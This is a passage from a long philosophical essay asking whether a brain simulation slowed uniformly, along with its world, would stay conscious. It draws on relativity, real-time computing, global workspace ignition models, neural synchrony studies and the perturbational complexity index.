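A sceptic could also deny that the slowed spectator has beliefs. Chalmers accepts that experience fades as people fall asleep, and doesn't find this odd because their thinking declines too. If thinking and feeling both required a certain speed, they could fade together as S rose, and the spectator would have no mistaken beliefs. The gradual argument therefore works best against people who grant that the slowed brain still thinks and doubt only that it feels. A sceptic who denies both would have to explain how the spectator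 still remembers the score, follows the play and changes their mind about the referee.

### A traveller near the speed of light

Relativity seems to offer a real example of uniform slowing, which is why it came up in the discussion of the pen-and-paper argument. Special relativity implies that a clock moving at speed *v* runs slow, as measured from Earth, by the factor

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. To stretch one second of a traveller's thought over a thousand years on Earth, a spaceship would have to come within about five parts in 10²² of the speed of light. In Earth's frame of reference, everything on board slows equally, including the traveller's neurons, the clocks and the atoms of the ship. The traveller is still conscious. If slowness in somebody else's frame could prevent consciousness, the traveller and the people on Earth would each be unconscious in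 the other's frame, since each measures the other's clocks as running slow.

But the simulation is slow even by a clock beside it. Vasco objects that the traveller is no evidence for functionalism's prediction that a computation can be conscious however slowly it runs in its own frame. A system's proper time is the time shown by a clock that travels with it, and observers in every frame agree on how much of it has passed. Someone who thinks consciousness needs a minimum speed can define that speed in proper time, in which case the traveller meets the minimum and the simulation does not.

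On the ship, the atoms slow down with the brain, so a thought takes as many atomic vibrations as it does on Earth. In the simulation, a thought takes 32 billion times as many. The sceptic is therefore claiming that consciousness depends on how fast a brain runs compared with the atoms around it. That could be true, but relativity gives no reason to accept or reject it.

### When timing is part of the task

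The main philosophical objection to ignoring physical time comes from Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*. They argue that for many computers, performing the right steps in the right order isn't enough. Their example is *Pac-Man* on the Atari 2600, an early home games console. Pac-Man eats round dots in the arcade original but small rectangles on the Atari.

The Atari had no dedicated video memory, so its program had to keep redrawing the maze as the television's electron beam swept across the screen, at one line every 63.6 millionths of a second. Its graphics chip was built to draw mazes with two matching halves, but the halves stopped matching as Pac-Man ate the dots. The program therefore had to set the graphics for the left half before the beam began each line, then change them just before the beam reached the right half. The processor was so slow that programmers could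 only manage rectangles. Ritchie and Klein write that what counts is "accurate timing, not mere speed". A program that made its changes too early would have ruined the picture, as would a slower one.

Engineers call this real-time computing and distinguish several kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline means total failure, and Ritchie and Klein count the Atari's as hard. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, but the system can keep working after an occasional miss, as a video call does after losing a frame. After a soft deadline, a result gradually loses value, like a web page that is slow to load.

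Ritchie and Klein argue that for a real-time computer such as an autopilot, the deadline is part of the task, not a hardware detail separate from a timeless computation. An autopilot that works out how to land only after the plane has hit the ground has failed to land it. By contrast, an adding machine's looks and price aren't part of its task, because an ugly, expensive one still adds. Redefining the task as producing answer A at time T doesn't help, because we would still need to explain how the machine reliably delivers A at T, and that explanation has to mention the hardware. They conclude that if the brain is also a real-time computer, a purely abstract account of it will be inadequate.

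They are right about the Atari and probably about the brain, but they are explaining how systems perform tasks, not experience. They also say that a computer's deadlines depend on the other systems it works with. If the Atari ran a thousand times more slowly on an ordinary television, the game would be unplayable. If the television slowed down too, taking 63.6 milliseconds per line, the program would still meet every deadline. Each complete picture would take about 17 seconds to draw, which is far too slow for an ordinary player, but a player slowed by the same factor could play normally.

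A slowed brain with a camera in our world would therefore miss its deadlines, but it would meet them all if its world were slowed equally. Dennett's argument about speed reaches the same conclusion. To argue from deadlines that the brain in the slowed world isn't conscious, a critic would have to show that experience itself must meet a deadline set by something outside that world.

### Relative and absolute timing

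The parts of a brain also need signals from one another to arrive on time. Klein's *Polychrony and the process view of computation* (2020) discusses a model by Eugene Izhikevich in which neurons form polychronous circuits, groups that fire in a particular pattern over time. The neurons in a group needn't all fire at once (Klein, *Polychronous Neural Assemblies and the Process View of Computation*). A neuron can also belong to several groups, and its timing relative to other neurons determines its role in each.

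In a simplified case, neurons A and B both send signals to C and D. A's signal takes 1 millisecond to reach C and 5 to reach D, while B's takes 5 to reach C and 1 to reach D. If B fires 4 milliseconds before A, both signals reach C together and can make it fire, but they reach D 8 milliseconds apart and have less effect. If A fires 4 milliseconds before B, the signals reach D together instead. A list of which neurons fired would not show this difference, and Klein concludes that we need to think of computation as a process in time.

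If each simulated millisecond takes a year, the delays become one year and five years. B fires four years before A, and their signals still reach C together. They reach D eight years apart, and by then the first has faded as much as it would have at normal speed, because the fading has slowed too. But if only the delays were stretched and the neurons kept their normal speed, the signals would reach C four years apart. The first would have faded long before the second arrived, so C would not fire. Polychronous circuits are therefore a strong reason to keep the brain's internal timings in proportion, but they give no reason to think those timings must be in milliseconds.

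The claim that timing matters to consciousness could mean several things, and uniform slowing conflicts with only one of them.

| What consciousness might require | Brain and world slowed together | Only the brain slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that arrive on time relative to the brain's other processes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses that come in time for the surroundings | Yes | No |
| A minimum number of events per second on a local clock | No | No |

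Klein's work on polychrony supports the first requirement, and Ritchie and Klein's argument supports the second as part of what a brain does. Neither supports the third, the only one that would make the slowed simulation unconscious even if its garden is slowed too.

### What functionalists say about physical time

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by level and degree. Level 1 concerns which outputs a system gives for which inputs, level 2 the algorithm it uses, and level 3 its physical make-up. Degree 1 objections are challenges to computational functionalism that don't rule out conscious digital computers, degree 2 objections are that there are serious practical obstacles, and degree 3 objections are that digital consciousness is impossible. They place the fifth objection, "Physical time matters", at level 2 and degree 1, without endorsing it. In support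 of the objection, they cite Ritchie and Klein, along with Derek Shiller's question about what would happen to an experience if its computation paused midway for 1,000 years.

A degree 1 objection is the most damaging kind for the slowed simulation. If the objection succeeded, the simulation could be conscious at S = 1 and lose its consciousness purely by running slowly. The objection is mild for digital computers in general, because a fast enough chip can match the timing of a brain.

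Campero and colleagues also compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the same algorithm laid out on a wall. Both have the states in the right order, but they seem importantly different. One can agree and still think speed is irrelevant, because each state in the slowed simulation still produces the next, unlike the states described on the wall.

Some definitions of functionalism include speed. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, a critical essay, separates a theoretical version of the view from a practical one. In the theoretical version, a simulation that was perfect down to the atom would have the same experience as the brain. The practical version requires less detail but adds that the simulation runs at the same speed as the real world. These conditions would be enough for consciousness but aren't claimed to be necessary,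 so a functionalist who accepts the practical version can still think that a slower simulation would be conscious.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend simulated minds against the familiar objection that simulated water isn't wet. They distinguish a system that an observer merely interprets as a brain from one that has the brain's causal organisation in its own workings. The second kind must give the right outputs and also respond as the brain would when someone interferes with its inner parts.

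Their toy example has two registers, *x* and *y*, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if either the old value of *x* or an outside input was 1, but not both. A machine with two real registers wired this way has the right organisation, because resetting *y* has the right effects on everything that follows. A table that lists the correct output for every series of inputs doesn't, because it needn't contain anything that does what *y* does.

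They then prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any system with that organisation has the same conscious properties as the original. They admit that the proof follows almost directly from the definitions. It is still useful because critics have to name the piece of organisation that a simulation lacks and explain why consciousness needs it.

Speed could be such a piece. Kanai and Ma work out their definitions for systems that move in discrete steps, and compared step by step, the two-register machine is the same whether it updates every nanosecond or every year. Compared second by second, the fast and slow machines wouldn't match, because the slow one reaches each state later. Kanai and Ma allow that features such as temporal continuity may matter, in which case a simulation would have to reproduce them. They also suggest that Block's nation may lack the "temporal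 density" of a brain. The slowed simulation lacks it too if density means events per second, but has as much as a living brain if it means events per unit of simulated time.

The companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), requires a conscious system's states to constrain one another in ways that interference would reveal, and says this requirement bears most directly on how parts are coupled in time. In the slowed simulation, a spike may take five years to arrive, but the receiving neuron has slowed by the same factor, so the coupling is as tight as before unless we measure it in seconds.

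*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical: behaviour, computation, causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. Uniform slowing makes no difference to behaviour or computation if we count time in steps and slow the world as well. It could make a difference at the level of the organism, because living processes have to keep up with the physical world. Anil Seth, a co-author, has argued that brains are tied to physical time in a way that algorithms aren't.

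## Would global ignition still happen if it took centuries?

Global workspace theory is a good test of the argument about equal slowing because it identifies becoming conscious of something with a particular event in the brain, and researchers have measured when that event usually happens. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed the theory in the 1980s, suggested that the mind consists largely of specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. One might recognise faces, for example, while another turns sounds into words. The processors compete for a shared workspace that can hold very little at once, and the workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. The person can then describe it, remember it, reason about it and act on it. According to the theory, information is conscious when it is available throughout the system.

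In *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, Dehaene and Changeux (2011) propose that the workspace consists of neurons with unusually long axons, the fibres that carry spikes, and that these neurons are most common in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas of the cortex. Information enters the workspace through ignition, which in a living brain begins about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. In a simulation that ran one millisecond of brain activity per year, ignition would begin about 200 to 300 years after the picture appears.

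### How ignition works

When a picture of a dog flashes on a screen, activity sweeps forward through the brain's visual areas for about the first 200 milliseconds. This can happen in full even if the viewer later reports seeing nothing. During the sweep, neurons that represent rival interpretations of the picture inhibit one another. Higher areas also send signals back to lower ones, strengthening the activity that triggered those signals. If the activity is strong enough, each round of signals makes the next stronger, until a network of distant areas can keep itself active without further input from the picture.

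At that point the workspace has ignited. Neurons that represent the dog stay active in many areas, most other workspace neurons fall silent, and the long axons carry the information to the systems for speech, memory and planning. After a few hundred milliseconds the activity dies down, and something else can enter the workspace.

These loops take time to set up. If a second image, called a mask, follows the picture too closely, the viewer doesn't see the picture. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) puts the critical interval at about 50 milliseconds, which models of conscious access explain as the time the loops need to become self-sustaining.

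Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated the process with 960 neurons. Their network has four levels, each with one group of 120 neurons for each of two rival stimuli. Signals climb one level at a time through fast connections and return through slower connections that reach every lower level. When a very short current stimulated the lowest level, a brief wave of activity rose and died out. Above a critical duration, the higher levels sent back enough activity to keep the lower ones going, and all the groups for that stimulus fired for 200 to 300 milliseconds, however short the stimulus was. The critical duration was about 5 milliseconds in an alert network and more than 30 in a drowsy one. When the downward connections were switched off, the first wave still climbed but did not lead to ignition.

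They also gave the network the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. After the first wave, it either fired strongly or hardly responded, with few results in between. The outcome depended partly on the network's own rhythms, because ignition was more likely if the first spikes arrived when neurons in the lowest area were already close to firing. In a simulation running at one simulated millisecond per year, each cycle of those rhythms would last roughly 25 to 30 years, so whether the simulated person saw a flash could depend on which decade it arrived in.

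Ignition ends in the model because each spike slightly strengthens a current that makes the next spike harder to produce, until this current overcomes the neurons' excitation of one another. When Dehaene and Changeux removed this current, the activity continued more or less indefinitely. An active group of neurons also suppresses its rival. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003), in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data*, had already used a version of the model to show how this suppression could make people miss the second of two pictures shown in quick succession. More recently, *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* described a spiking network that learned a conditioning task and reproduced both ignition and the reverberation that follows.

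### Ignition in one equation

A single equation is enough to show why ignition has a threshold, and what slowing does to it. Let *r* be the activity of the workspace neurons for one picture, from 0 (silent) to 1 (firing as fast as they can), and let *I* be the input from the picture. Then

τ d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *F*(*r* + *I*)

*F*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*x* − 0.5)/0.1))

The term −*r* makes activity fade when nothing supports it. *F* is the support the neurons get from the picture and from one another. *F* is close to 0 when *r* + *I* is well below 0.5, rises steeply around 0.5, and is close to 1 well above it. The time constant τ sets how quickly activity responds.

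With no picture, activity holds steady wherever *r* = *F*(*r*), which happens at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. The middle value is unstable. At *r* = 0.51, the support is about 0.525, more than the neurons need to hold steady, so their activity climbs. Just below 0.5, the support is too low and activity sinks. The network therefore has two stable states, one nearly silent and one nearly at full activity. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* defines ignition as a switch from a stable low firing rate to a stable high one.

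When the equation is solved numerically, a pulse of *I* = 0.6 takes about 0.73τ to raise *r* to 0.5 in a silent network. If the pulse stops after 0.5τ, *r* reaches only about 0.37 and then falls back. If the pulse lasts τ, *r* reaches 0.62 and then keeps rising without any input, passing 0.9 about 1.9τ later. A pulse weaker than about 0.18 doesn't ignite the network, however long it lasts.

The neurons in Dehaene and Changeux's network have a time constant, τ, of 10 milliseconds, so the pulse must last at least 7.3 milliseconds. If we slow everything so that each millisecond takes a year, τ becomes ten years and the pulse must last at least 7.3 years. The activity still passes through the same values in the same order, because every duration in the previous paragraph is a multiple of τ. A ten-year pulse takes the network's activity past 0.9 about 29 years after the pulse begins, and the network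 then stays active by itself.

This is much quicker than ignition in a real brain, which involves several areas and slower connections. The equation also leaves out neural fatigue, so its network never switches off. Adding these features would introduce more time constants, but ignition would still happen as long as the slowdown stretched them all by the same factor.

### Slowing some parts and not others

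Ignition can fail if only some parts of the simulation slow down. For example, if the neurons run at one simulated millisecond per year but the picture still appears for ten ordinary milliseconds, *r* in the equation would rise by about two parts in 100 billion and then fall back.

The same problem affects single neurons. Take a neuron that fires when its total input reaches 1.5, and suppose that each incoming spike adds 1 to the total, which then fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. One spike isn't enough to make it fire. But if a second spike arrives 5 milliseconds after the first, the total is

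1 + e^(−5/10) ≈ 1.61

and the neuron fires. Two spikes can be up to about 6.9 milliseconds apart and still have this effect. As with the polychronous circuits, stretching only the gap, here by a factor of 1,000, stops the neuron from firing, and stretching the fading as well makes it fire again.

| Gap between spikes | Time constant | Total when the second arrives | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
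| 5 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 1.61 | Yes |
| 5 seconds | 10 milliseconds | 1.00 | No |
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.61 | Yes |
| 5 milliseconds | 10 seconds | 2.00 | Yes |

The last row also shows a malfunction, though a less obvious one. With a time constant of 10 seconds, the neuron fires for any two spikes that arrive within 6.9 seconds of each other, so it no longer responds only to spikes that nearly coincide. Ignition depends on a huge number of neurons adding up their inputs. If only the gaps between spikes stretch, the loops get too little support to sustain themselves, while stretching only the fading lets unrelated signals add up and might ignite the network when they shouldn't.

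Other kinds of uneven slowing would stop ignition from ending. In Dehaene and Changeux's model, each spike tires a neuron, and this effect fades over about 200 milliseconds. A neuron firing 50 times a second adds to the effect every 20 milliseconds, so it can grow to about ten times what a single spike produces. If everything else slowed to one millisecond per year while the effect still faded in 200 milliseconds of real time, it would be gone long before the next spike arrived 20 years later and would never build up. The simulated brain might ignite once and then stay stuck on the same picture.

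Multiple sclerosis may be a mild natural case of uneven slowing. The disease damages the insulation around axons, which slows or blocks signals between distant areas without slowing the neurons themselves to match. Dehaene and Changeux report that patients in its earliest stage needed a longer interval between a picture and a mask to see the picture. The size of the effect was related to damage to some of the long-distance connections, and the patients still processed unseen pictures unconsciously. Because the disease weakens connections as well as delaying them, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from timing. The result fits the model, in which weaker downward connections raise the critical duration.

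### Updating one neuron at a time

In a serial simulation that runs at one millisecond per year, the neuron still fires, because its input fades only when the program computes a step. The simulation seems to have the fault in the second row of the table when the two spikes are timed by a clock beside the machine, which shows them reaching the neuron five years apart.

With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the program computes ten steps a year. The first spike raises the neuron's stored total to 1. At each step, the program multiplies that total by about 0.99, and after fifty steps, or five years, it has fallen to 0.61. The second spike then brings it to 1.61. While the processor computes the other neurons, the stored number stays the same. If the machine held the total as an electric charge that leaked in real time, the charge would disappear during the wait and the neuron would not fire.

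Another experiment by Dehaene and Changeux shows how little physical time matters to ignition in a simulation. They found a moment at which their network ignited spontaneously, then reran the simulation from the same starting state, adding a stimulus for the rival group. If the stimulus arrived during the spontaneous ignition, it sent only a short wave up the hierarchy. If it arrived before or after, it ignited the network normally. The second run took place later in physical time, but the effect of the stimulus depended on when it arrived in simulated time.

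It's less clear that serial ignition counts as ignition under the theory. When a living brain ignites, neurons in distant areas are active at the same time. This never happens in the serial machine, so someone could object that nothing is spreading across the system.

A workspace theorist could reply that information is globally available if the systems for speech, memory and planning can use it, and in the serial simulation they can. If the picture shows a dog, the speech neurons produce the word "dog" at the right step, and they would have produced a different word if it had shown a cat. The objection therefore depends on a further claim, that the parts must be active at the same physical moment. That claim might be true, but it doesn't follow from the idea that consciousness is the global availability of information.

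### Does the theory need milliseconds?

Workspace theorists often describe ignition as sudden, and one could argue that nothing that takes decades is sudden. But in this theory the word mainly describes how the result depends on the strength of the stimulus. *The Ignition Index* (2026) gives the usual formula for the probability that a stimulus of strength *s* will cause ignition:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(*s* − *s*₀)))

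Here *s*₀ is the threshold and β is the steepness of the curve. With a threshold of 0.5 and a β of 50, raising the strength from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the chance of ignition from about 8 per cent to 92 per cent. Time doesn't appear in the formula. The paper measures ignition in language models by using successive layers as a stand-in for processing time, a substitution it describes as imperfect.

Ignition is also sudden in time. In *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, one of his 2026 lectures at the Collège de France, Dehaene describes an experiment in which the brain's responses to seen and unseen words were alike at first, then diverged abruptly at about 270 milliseconds. In the slowed simulation, the two responses would stay alike for about 270 years and diverge over the following decades, a change just as abrupt relative to the time before it.

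Some statements of the theory do mention milliseconds. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) lists "an operating cycle of 100–200 ms" among the properties that Baars proposed for conscious events. If this were a strict requirement, it would rule out the slowed simulation. But the paper defines a global workspace by its function, as a hub that binds and propagates signals, and applies the term to computer systems as well as brains. The figure is better read as a measurement of how fast human brains carry out this function.

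The network models support that reading. Dehaene and Changeux say that the 200 to 300 milliseconds for which their network stays active depend on their choice of parameters and are "only to be taken as indicative." They consider the more general result to be that a brief stimulus leads to activity of a roughly fixed length.

Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, separates the workspace from the brain even further. He first describes it in what he calls "biology-free" terms, as a pattern of connections and dynamics, and only then looks for that pattern in real neurons. In his account, groups of processes form temporary coalitions, and the system lingers in one before moving to another. If everything slows equally, each coalition lasts longer, but the coalitions and their order stay the same.

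In *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, another of the 2026 lectures, Dehaene calls consciousness a computational property that machines could have. He thinks a self-conscious machine would need both a workspace and knowledge of itself, including how fast its own modules work. The slowed person could have this self-knowledge too. They might believe that they need half a second to read a word, and they would be right by every clock in their simulated garden.

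Living brains also vary in when they ignite. Dehaene reports that if people are busy with one task when the signal for a second arrives, their late brain response to the second signal is delayed, and they don't notice the delay when they estimate how long they took. This shows only that ignition can start late. It might still run at its normal speed once it starts. Infants are a better comparison, because the period in which one picture makes them miss another seems to be much longer than in adults. Both effects are far smaller than a slowdown by a factor of 32 billion.

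All the evidence linking ignition to consciousness comes from brains running at S = 1, so it can't distinguish a theory that requires ignition from one that requires ignition within a second. Schwitzgebel (2026) raises a more general version of this problem in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, arguing that even if the theory were true of every vertebrate, it's hard to see what evidence could show that it holds for all possible minds. Someone who adds a speed limit to the theory therefore doesn't contradict any experiment, but they would need to explain why making information globally available stops being enough when it happens slowly.

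### Loops within the visual system

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory, which requires less for consciousness than a global workspace. In this theory, we become conscious of a picture when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and the two begin to interact. As Dehaene and Changeux describe the evidence, neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex respond to a picture in two phases. The first reflects the picture itself. The second is slower, and it is stronger in neurons responding to a figure than in those responding to the background. Only the second phase closely tracks whether the monkey detects the figure, and it vanishes under anaesthesia.

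Lamme thinks that loops within the visual areas may be enough for an experience that the person can't report. Workspace theorists classify the same activity as preconscious, meaning it could become conscious if attention turned to it. The two theories therefore place the start of experience at different times. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes one proposed marker of awareness at around 200 milliseconds, over the back of the head, and a later one that workspace theorists prefer. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* found that the signals that don't depend on reporting are early and brief, while the late ones do depend on it. This fits Lamme's view, although an early signal could also be a step towards experience rather than experience itself. Lamme's view implies that a simulation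 shown a picture in 1726 would see it in about 1926, while the workspace theory implies that it would see it about a century later.

Equal slowing affects these smaller loops in the same way as the workspace. In Dehaene and Changeux's network, a signal takes about 3 milliseconds to reach the next area and 8 to come back. If activity in the lower area fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, about a third of it remains when the signal returns, so the signal can interact with it. If only the signal's travel time were ten times longer, less than one part in 50,000 of the activity would remain, but if the fading also took ten times longer, about a third would remain, as before.

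Recurrent processing theory is less clearly a claim about computation than workspace theory is, but slowing a simulation makes no difference on either a computational or a biological reading. If feedback matters because of how it changes activity in the lower areas, a slowed simulation still has it, whereas if it matters as a biological process in living neurons, the simulation lacks it at any speed.

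### Is ignition all or nothing?

Researchers also disagree about whether ignition has a sharp threshold. In Dehaene's version, information either enters the workspace completely or stays out. Dennett compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees. On this view, information might influence some of the brain's systems and not others. Schwitzgebel gives the example of visual illusions that make one object look smaller than another, even though the hand still opens to the correct width to grasp it. He adds that defenders of all-or-nothing ignition can explain such cases as unconscious communication between modules.

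Experiments give both sides some support. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* found the all-or-nothing pattern in hearing, even when listeners didn't have to report anything. *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring* reports that, in a participant whose mind was free to wander, 14 of 96 recorded neurons fired more as a stimulus became stronger. But graded firing in some neurons doesn't establish that experience is graded. Dehaene describes both patterns in a single experiment, with gradual selection at about 170 milliseconds and all-or-nothing selection at about 370.

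The one-equation model can represent either view. The network has two stable states only if the maximum slope of *F* is above 1. Increasing the width of *F* from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers that slope from 2.5 to about 0.83, so the network has only one stable state and its activity rises smoothly with the input. Changing τ has no effect on the slope, so slowing a brain will not change whether it ignites all at once or makes information available by degrees.

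Slowing does make the transition easier to notice. With a pulse lasting one τ, the network takes about 2.8τ to go from *r* = 0.1 to *r* = 0.9. If τ is 10 milliseconds, that is 28 milliseconds at normal speed and 28 years at one simulated millisecond per year. There may be no exact moment when the simulated person starts to see the picture, even on the all-or-nothing view, because the theory doesn't specify which value of *r* marks the start of experience. But the network passes through the same intermediate states at normal speed, so the uncertainty exists there too.

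## Does brain evidence show that consciousness needs synchronised activity?

Some neuroscientists think that we become conscious of a picture or a word only when distant parts of the brain synchronise their activity to within a few milliseconds. This seems to count against a simulation that takes a year to run each millisecond, and the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett has used findings of this kind to argue that a mind can't be spread out over time. But the findings come from brains running at roughly their ordinary speed. They would count against the slowed simulation only if they showed that consciousness depends on milliseconds of clock time, and not only on the relative timing of different groups of neurons.

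### Words that people see and words they miss

In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) flashed words at 15 volunteers for 33 milliseconds each, with a pattern of shapes just before and after every word. Changing the brightness of the shapes made the same word visible or invisible. About half a second later a second word appeared, and the volunteers judged whether it matched the first. They were right 94.5 per cent of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when it was invisible. The invisible words still had some effect. In a separate test, 20 volunteers classified a word about 15 milliseconds faster if an invisible word from the same category came before it.

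Electrodes on the volunteers' scalps recorded their EEG, the faint electrical signals that brain activity produces. Seen and unseen words set off gamma oscillations of similar strength. The earliest difference came 80 to 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, when oscillations at 50 to 57 hertz were more closely synchronised across the brain for seen words. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.044, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). Melloni and colleagues suggest that this brief synchronisation triggers ignition.

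They measured it with a "phase-locking value":

PLV = |(1/*N*) Σ e^(*i*Δφ)|

Phase is an oscillation's position in its cycle, Δφ is the difference in phase between two electrodes on one trial, and the sum runs over all *N* trials. If one electrode is a quarter of a cycle ahead on every trial, the PLV is 1. If the two are in phase on half the trials and half a cycle apart on the rest, the terms cancel and the PLV is 0. The PLV can be high even when the two electrodes peak at different times, and in this experiment the lags were not centred on zero. "Synchrony" here therefore means a fairly steady phase relation between two rhythms rather than simultaneous activity.

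Uniform slowing leaves the PLV unchanged. A 50-hertz rhythm has a cycle of 20 milliseconds, so a lag of 5 milliseconds is a quarter of a cycle. At one simulated millisecond per year, the cycle takes 20 years and the lag lasts five, still a quarter of the cycle. A scientist who used the laboratory clock to search the slowed brain for a 50-hertz rhythm would not find one, but would find the same pattern after correcting for S.

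Later work has made it less clear which rhythm matters, and when. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* describes a similar comparison of visible and masked words, using electrodes inside the skull. Visible words increased synchrony between distant sites in the slower beta range, and only after 300 to 500 milliseconds, but not in the high-gamma range. In both experiments, seeing a word went with some long-distance coordination. But if a burst of gamma synchrony at about 100 milliseconds were the essential event, the electrodes inside the skull should have had a good chance of detecting it.

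More synchrony doesn't mean more consciousness. *Global field synchronization reveals rapid eye movement sleep as most synchronized brain state in the human EEG* reports more synchrony in REM sleep, when vivid dreams are most common, than in waking. Very strong synchrony can also occur during seizures and anaesthesia in which people lose consciousness.

### A magnetic pulse in the sleeping brain

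Two brain areas can be synchronised without affecting each other, for example because both respond to a third. To find out whether one area was affecting another, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head makes the neurons beneath it fire. As six volunteers fell asleep, the coil sent a pulse about every two seconds into the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements.

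While the volunteers were awake, the area under the coil responded after about 15 milliseconds. Waves of activity then spread to connected areas several centimetres away, and the whole response lasted about 300 milliseconds. People often report on waking from deep sleep early in the night that they were experiencing little or nothing. During this sleep, the first response was stronger than in wakefulness, but it did not spread and ended within about 150 milliseconds.

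The sleeping brain had lost most of the influence of one area on another, but its cortex still responded to the pulse promptly, and other experiments had found that distant areas can stay synchronised in deep sleep. The result is therefore not evidence that consciousness needs speed. Uniform slowing preserves the influence between areas, so a pulse into a slowed waking brain would still spread, over about 300 years. In a scattered brain, the pulse would not spread even at full speed.

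The basic finding has held up well. Ferrarelli, Massimini and colleagues saw much the same breakdown when a sedative made people unconscious (*Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness*). Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2010) confirmed the finding for deep sleep (*Cortical reactivity and effective connectivity during REM sleep in humans*). They also found that the response spread more widely and lasted longer in REM sleep than in deep sleep, though not as much as in waking.

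Falling asleep changes more than consciousness, so other researchers have looked for differences within non-REM sleep. In an experiment described in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, volunteers received pulses, then woke and said whether they had been dreaming. The pulses had produced a larger negative wave and a shorter response when volunteers reported no experience than when they reported a dream. A larger wave is a sign that neurons fall silent soon after becoming active, which would break the chain of activity. *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep*, which used pulses to a different area, found less low-frequency synchrony during dreaming and no difference in how strongly the front and back of the brain influenced each other. The distinction between activity that spreads and activity that doesn't therefore needs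 some refinement, but neither result suggests that consciousness depends on a fixed number of milliseconds.

### Measuring how complex the response is

The pulse experiments led to the perturbational complexity index, one of the most successful measures of consciousness so far. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues tested it in 208 recording sessions with 52 people (*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, 2013).

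To calculate the index, researchers record the brain's response for 300 milliseconds after a magnetic pulse and estimate which parts of the cortex produced it. They then fill in a grid with a row for each part and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere. A compression program, similar to those that shrink computer files, measures how much information the grid contains. A repetitive row such as 01010101 is easier to compress than an irregular one such as 01101000. Finally, the researchers adjust the result for how many 1s and 0s the grid has.

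The score is high only if the pulse affects many areas and they respond in different ways. A response confined to one area scores low because most of the grid is empty. If the whole cortex responds in the same way, the score is also low, because every row repeats the others.

| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |
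| Minimally conscious after brain injury | 0.32–0.49 |
| Partly sedated with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Deep sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Unconscious under midazolam, xenon or propofol | 0.12–0.31 |

One volunteer who reported a dream after REM sleep scored 0.46 on the index. In another sleeper, a stronger pulse made much of the cortex respond together for a few hundred milliseconds, but the index was only 0.23, compared with 0.51 when the same person was awake. This counts against the view that widespread synchrony is enough for consciousness.

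Casali and colleagues found that the gap between conscious and unconscious people's scores on the index grew fastest between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the pulse. But the compression program uses the order of the 1s and 0s, not how long each column lasted. If a brain scores 0.55 at S = 1, a uniformly slowed copy also scores 0.55, provided the recording lasts 300 years instead of 300 milliseconds. If the recording lasts 300 milliseconds by the laboratory clock, the copy shows no response. Researchers would have to choose a clock before measuring anything, so the index can't settle the matter.

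This finding has held up best in later work. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) describes how researchers tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, then applied it to patients who couldn't. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation in Rats* reports that a version for rats also falls sharply under anaesthesia, perhaps because neurons briefly stop firing. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) still treats the index as a general marker of consciousness. But the index measures how richly the parts of a brain affect one another, so its success is evidence that causal links matter, not that synchronised activity does.

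### A contest between two theories

A much larger experiment tested synchrony and ignition together. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Cogitate consortium. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand what would count as a failure, and teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. Of these, 120 lay in an MRI scanner, 102 had the magnetic fields around their heads recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

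The experiment tested what the brain does for as long as an experience lasts. Every picture was easy to see, so unlike Melloni's experiment, it didn't compare seen with unseen pictures.

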